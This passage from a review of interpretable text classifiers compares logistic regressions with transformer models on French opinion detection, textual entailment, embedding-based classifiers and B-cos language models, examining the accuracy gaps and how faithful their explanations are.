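None of these studies gives the same readers both written reasons and explanations from a model with linguistic features. Naveed and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reasons with highlights from another classifier, and Patil used a logistic regression but did not involve readers. It is therefore unknown whether people would prefer a transformer's written reasons to the simpler model's explanations.

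A fair comparison would also put the simple model's explanation into words. A short program could use each feature's coefficient and value to fill in a template, producing sentences such as "This looks like opinion mainly because six of its twenty sentences end in an exclamation mark." The same text would always get the same explanation, which would report a contribution the model had actually calculated. If readers liked these explanations as much as ChatGPT's reasons, much of the preference in the fake-review study would come from the prose rather than the more powerful model behind it.

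## How much accuracy the simple model gives up

The logistic regression classified 88.9% of the RTBF test articles correctly, compared with 96.6% for the best of the 200 transformers. Both kinds of model were trained on articles from the same website, though, and a classifier for social media would also have to classify articles from outlets that weren't in its training data.

### The same models on another newspaper

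Bogaert and colleagues tested both kinds of model, without retraining them, on 1,000 articles from *Le Soir*, the most popular daily newspaper in French-speaking Belgium. Half the articles were opinion and half were news. The best transformer's accuracy fell to 90.5% and the logistic regression's to 76.8%. A version of the regression with nine added features reached 80.6%. The table shows the number of mistakes per 1,000 articles.

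| Model | RTBF | *Le Soir* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, original features | 111 | 232 |
| Logistic regression, nine features added | 104 | 194 |
| Best CamemBERT model | 34 | 95 |

The original regression makes 77 more mistakes than the best transformer on RTBF articles and 137 more on *Le Soir*. The ratio falls, from 3.3 times as many mistakes on RTBF to 2.4 times as many on *Le Soir*, because the transformer makes so few on RTBF. A newsroom would probably care more about the number of extra mistakes than the ratio, since each one is an article with the wrong label.

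Both gaps are probably slightly overstated, because 96.6% and 90.5% are the best results among many transformers. In the later experiment on freezing, the fully fine-tuned models averaged 96.0% on in-domain articles, or 40 mistakes instead of 34. The paper gives only the best result for *Le Soir*, but with 1,000 articles, chance could shift that result by only about three percentage points in either direction, so it can't explain the gap.

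Article length may be one reason for the regression's trouble. News reports in *Le Soir* average 480 words and punctuation marks, compared with 360 at RTBF. The regression's measure of vocabulary (the corrected type-token ratio) tends to rise with length despite the correction, and a high value counts towards opinion. The regression may therefore have misclassified some long news reports as opinion.

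### Nine features from the transformer's word maps

The nine added features came from the transformers. Bogaert and colleagues took ten equally accurate CamemBERT models and used each to make LRP maps of the 1,000 RTBF test articles. For each model, they ranked the words that occurred at least ten times by their average weight. They kept only words that were in the top hundred for at least five models, which filtered out words that ranked high by chance with a single seed.

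They then read the fifty highest-ranked words for each class, looking for patterns that a program could count. The news list contained all seven days of the week and many reporting verbs, such as *précise* ("specifies") and *ajoute* ("adds"). The opinion list contained *imaginez* ("imagine"), *bref* ("in short"), *certes* ("admittedly") and *désastre* ("disaster"). The regression already covered some of these patterns, such as exclamation marks. A few words, such as *parking* and *flamandes* ("Flemish"), seemed to be accidents of the data.

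Six of the new features are proportions: verbs of thinking, verbs of quoting, passive verbs, discourse markers, and two kinds of time expression. One kind, such as "today", depends on when the author is writing, and the other does not. The other three features are averages, over the words of the article, of how concrete the words are, how easily they call up a mental picture, and how common they seem to people.

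On in-domain articles, the new features raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.6%, which is seven fewer mistakes per 1,000 articles. (The paper gives the gain as 0.8 percentage points, but these figures differ by 0.7.) An accuracy of 89% on 1,000 articles has a standard error of about one point, so a gain this small could easily be due to chance. The z value is about 0.7 by the researchers' formula and 0.5 by the usual one, far below the significance threshold of 1.96. The features also came from maps of the test articles, so even this small gain may be overstated.

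The result on *Le Soir* is better evidence, because none of its articles had influenced the choice of features. The regression made 38 fewer mistakes there, with a z of 2.9 by the researchers' formula and 2.1 by the usual one. Reporting verbs and discourse markers are used in journalism generally, which may be why they helped more on *Le Soir* than on the original data.

The new features closed more than a quarter of the gap on *Le Soir*, but the regression still made twice as many mistakes as the best transformer. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that transformers use properties of text that a feature-based model lacks and probably cannot include. They tried only one round of additions, which is weak evidence that such a model cannot include them. The maps they searched give one weight per word, so they were unlikely to find features that depend on combinations of words.

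### Does the trade-off have to exist?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She uses "interpretable" for models whose own form people can follow, not for black boxes explained afterwards. She argues that researchers often assume the conflict without showing it. Her example is a graph from the American defence research agency DARPA on which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but which has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

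Rudin's own evidence comes mostly from tables of measurements. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. In a project on electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same fixed dataset. The larger gains came from understanding the model and finding and correcting errors in the data. In such cases, a readable model can be more accurate than a black box because people can see what to fix.

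She also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Many different models can often achieve nearly the same accuracy on the same data, and she calls this set of models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand.

The French results only partly fit this argument. The 200 transformers show that many models with quite different word maps can be about equally accurate, but the best readable model so far is about seven percentage points less accurate than they are. A large set of equally accurate models is more likely to include a readable one, but it may not. Adding the nine features is an example of the process Rudin recommends, in which people study a model, improve the features and train again. She accepts black boxes as tools for this kind of exploration. Further rounds might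 close more of the gap.

Her claim is also narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it applies mainly to data that already consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences. A news article has no such features until someone chooses them, and that choice can lose information, such as the difference between a quotation and scare quotes.

A regression can include combinations as extra features, but only if someone specifies them. Eighteen features form only 153 pairs, so a researcher could test each one. A vocabulary of 30,000 words forms about 450 million pairs, and irony may depend on far more than two words. A transformer can learn useful combinations without anyone listing them.

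Rudin suggests that organisations using a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Naylor and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on their hospital notes. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 50%. The transformer BigBird scored 83.6%, and a logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 81.1%.

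The more compact models did much worse. A set of fifty simple rules scored 73.5%, and a small decision tree scored 51.0%. CORELS, the algorithm that found the three rules for predicting arrests, could not finish in a reasonable time. Naylor and colleagues expect that better features would help the rules and the tree, but point out that hand-made features are expensive to develop and maintain. On these notes, a linear model lost little accuracy, but only when it had a separate coefficient for each term.

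### Seventeen features for textual entailment

With only 17 features, a more recent model comes close to a transformer's accuracy. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) trains a logistic regression to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "A person is walking" follows from "A blonde woman is walking" because every woman is a person. The program looks up such relations in ConceptNet, a large database of links between words. The model's features include the share of things in the second sentence that are equivalent to, or more general than, something in the first.

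When every pair was either an entailment or a contradiction, the regression was 95.8% accurate, while the transformer RoBERTa had reached 98% in earlier work. The regression therefore made about 42 mistakes per 1,000 pairs, compared with 20 for RoBERTa. With a third class for pairs that are neither, the regression's accuracy dropped to 82.8%. Other researchers had relabelled these sentence pairs by stricter logical criteria. Trained on the original labels, BERT scored 88.7% and the regression 85.9% on the pairs whose labels stayed the same.

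Nine of the 17 features are harder to interpret than a count of adjectives because they come from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model or similar system. One of these is the entropy of a table of word similarities after the program has removed certain rows and columns, which few readers could check by looking at the sentences. Removing all nine lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points with two classes but by 3.2 points with three.

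The two-class task is easy for a simple model because contradictions in these sentences usually contain an opposite or a negation. A single feature was 94% accurate. It measures how many words match between the sentences and drops almost to zero when there is an opposite or a mismatched "not". The sentences come from a collection designed to avoid idioms and complicated names, so everyday text would probably be harder.

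The regression's mistakes support the argument about combinations. In one pair, a woman in a red dress is "putting away an instrument" in the first sentence and "playing an instrument" in the second. The regression gave a 99.5% probability that the second follows from the first. ConceptNet links instruments with playing, but no feature represents the fact that people don't play an instrument while putting it away. Torres-Moreno and colleagues name gaps in such knowledge as the model's main limitation.

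### Logistic regression on embeddings

One way to get this knowledge into a logistic regression is to replace the linguist's features with a language model's embedding of the whole text. Buckmann and Hill (2024) did this in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*. They put each sentence into a classification prompt, ran the prompt through a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and trained a logistic regression to predict the class from the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer.

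Buckmann and Hill tested the method on 17 tasks, including spam, irony and the sentiment of financial news. Its average accuracy was 80% with 100 labelled examples and 83% with 400. GPT-4, given no examples, averaged 77%. With enough examples, the regression was more accurate than GPT-4 on 13 of the tasks, though many of the differences were small. The difference was statistically significant in the regression's favour on seven tasks and in GPT-4's on three. In a later version of the paper, *Improving text classification* (2025), they claim more cautiously that the method "often matches or exceeds" a large model.

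These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a simple model gives up. The regression had labelled examples and GPT-4 had none, and GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models far outperform it. More importantly, the "simple" classifier includes Llama 2, a transformer about 60 times the size of CamemBERT. Llama 2 does most of the computation, and the regression only draws the final boundary between the classes.

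The coefficients also lack the meaning that makes a linguistic feature useful. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, 3 and 1, with coefficients 2 and 0. The score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the second number seems irrelevant. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the embedding to 1.41 and 2.83, and the coefficients to 1.41 and 1.41. The score is still 6, but the two numbers now have equal coefficients. Rotating every embedding this way would leave all predictions unchanged, and Buckmann and Hill's penalty on large coefficients would be the same for both versions. A coefficient for adjectives, by contrast, applies to something people could recognise before the model was trained.

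With larger training sets, Buckmann and Hill often needed fewer than five of the 4,096 numbers to match the full regression's accuracy. Such a model is much shorter than Escouflaire's but still harder to understand.

To explain a decision, Buckmann and Hill therefore returned to word weights. They deleted one word at a time and measured how far the text moved relative to the boundary between the classes. The weights changed little when they trained the regression on different small samples. The two researchers also marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences of financial news. The rank correlation between the model's weights and one researcher's marks was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for whole phrases. Deleting a single word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which probably explains part of the difference. These weights may be useful, but they explain a black box, much like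 the explanations for a frozen CamemBERT.

A language model could instead propose named features, such as "the author addresses the reader directly", and then score each article on them. This would automate the search that Bogaert and colleagues did by hand, and a reader could understand every coefficient. But unlike a count of question marks, the scores would come from an opaque model. Readers could check a score only by judging the article themselves, and they might disagree.

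### A transformer that supplies its own word weights

B-cos language models approach the problem from the other side. Instead of making a simple model more accurate, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, changed the transformer so that its word weights follow directly from its computation. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a list of weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos layer leaves out the constant, scales w to length 1 and computes

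output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

The cosine is close to 1 when the input and the weights point in nearly the same direction, close to −1 when they point in nearly opposite directions, and close to 0 when they have little in common. The researchers mostly used B = 1.5, which means the extra factor keeps 90% of the output if the cosine is 0.81 but only 50% if it is 0.25. Because weak matches produce less output, training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

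Because no layer adds a constant, the whole computation for a given text reduces to one large multiplication. Each word piece makes a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score for the label, unlike CamemBERT's LRP weights. The explanation is still incomplete because it doesn't show why the score divides among the words as it does. The numbers in the multiplication depend on the text, so changing one word can alter the contributions of all the others.

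The change reduced accuracy only slightly on some tasks. Wang and colleagues report that BERT lost about one percentage point on news topics and on hate speech, though their detailed figures for hate speech show a drop of about two points, from 80.8% to 78.6%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%. Pre-training the altered model for much longer raised this to 91.8%, so part of the loss comes from limited training.

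The word weights were more faithful than those from the other methods in the study. When the researchers hid the words with the highest weights, the model's confidence in its label fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points more than with the strongest method for ordinary models. Five students rated the explanations of 50 texts from 1 to 5 for how well they understood them and how far they agreed with them. They gave B-cos significantly higher ratings than three methods applied to an ordinary BERT. However, the group was small, and the students didn't have to predict the model's labels from the explanations. The study also included no simple model, so it can't show whether B-cos word maps are as easy to understand as those of a logistic regression.

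A model with clear explanations can also be a worse model. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" were labeled "toxic". The ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 to 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 to 74%. Pushing the model harder to rely on a few words made it depend more on a misleading one. The word maps may help people notice this problem, but they don't correct it.

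B-cos addresses doubts about LRP, but it may not reduce the noise that Bogaert and Standaert measured, because faithful maps can still differ between seeds.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The gap depends strongly on the task. The next table adds the two experiments with fake hotel reviews, in which the simple models used word counts.

| Task | Simple model, mistakes per 1,000 | Transformer, mistakes per 1,000 | Difference |
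|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Arora and colleagues) | 122 | 102 | 20 |
| Entailment or contradiction | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| Entailment with three classes, unchanged labels | 141 | 113 | 28 |
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and colleagues) | 137 | 91 | 46 |

All four differences are smaller than the 77 extra mistakes on RTBF articles and the 137 on *Le Soir*. The gap seems small when particular words or relations between words indicate the class, such as "Chicago" in a fake review or "not" in a contradiction. It is larger when the evidence is the style of a whole article, and larger still when the articles come from a newspaper with different conventions.

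The amount of training data may also matter. The hotel collection has only 1,600 reviews, while the French models learned from 8,000 articles. Extra examples help a transformer more than a regression with eighteen coefficients, which can be estimated from few texts.

Escouflaire's regression for the French task is linear and uses only a short list of features. The models for hotel reviews are also linear, but they can use any word in their vocabulary. Some of the accuracy gap on the French task may therefore come from the short list rather than the model's linear form. A regression with one coefficient per word, trained on the same RTBF articles and tested on *Le Soir*, would help to separate the two effects. If it came close to CamemBERT, the gap would come mainly from restricting the model to features that a linguist can name.
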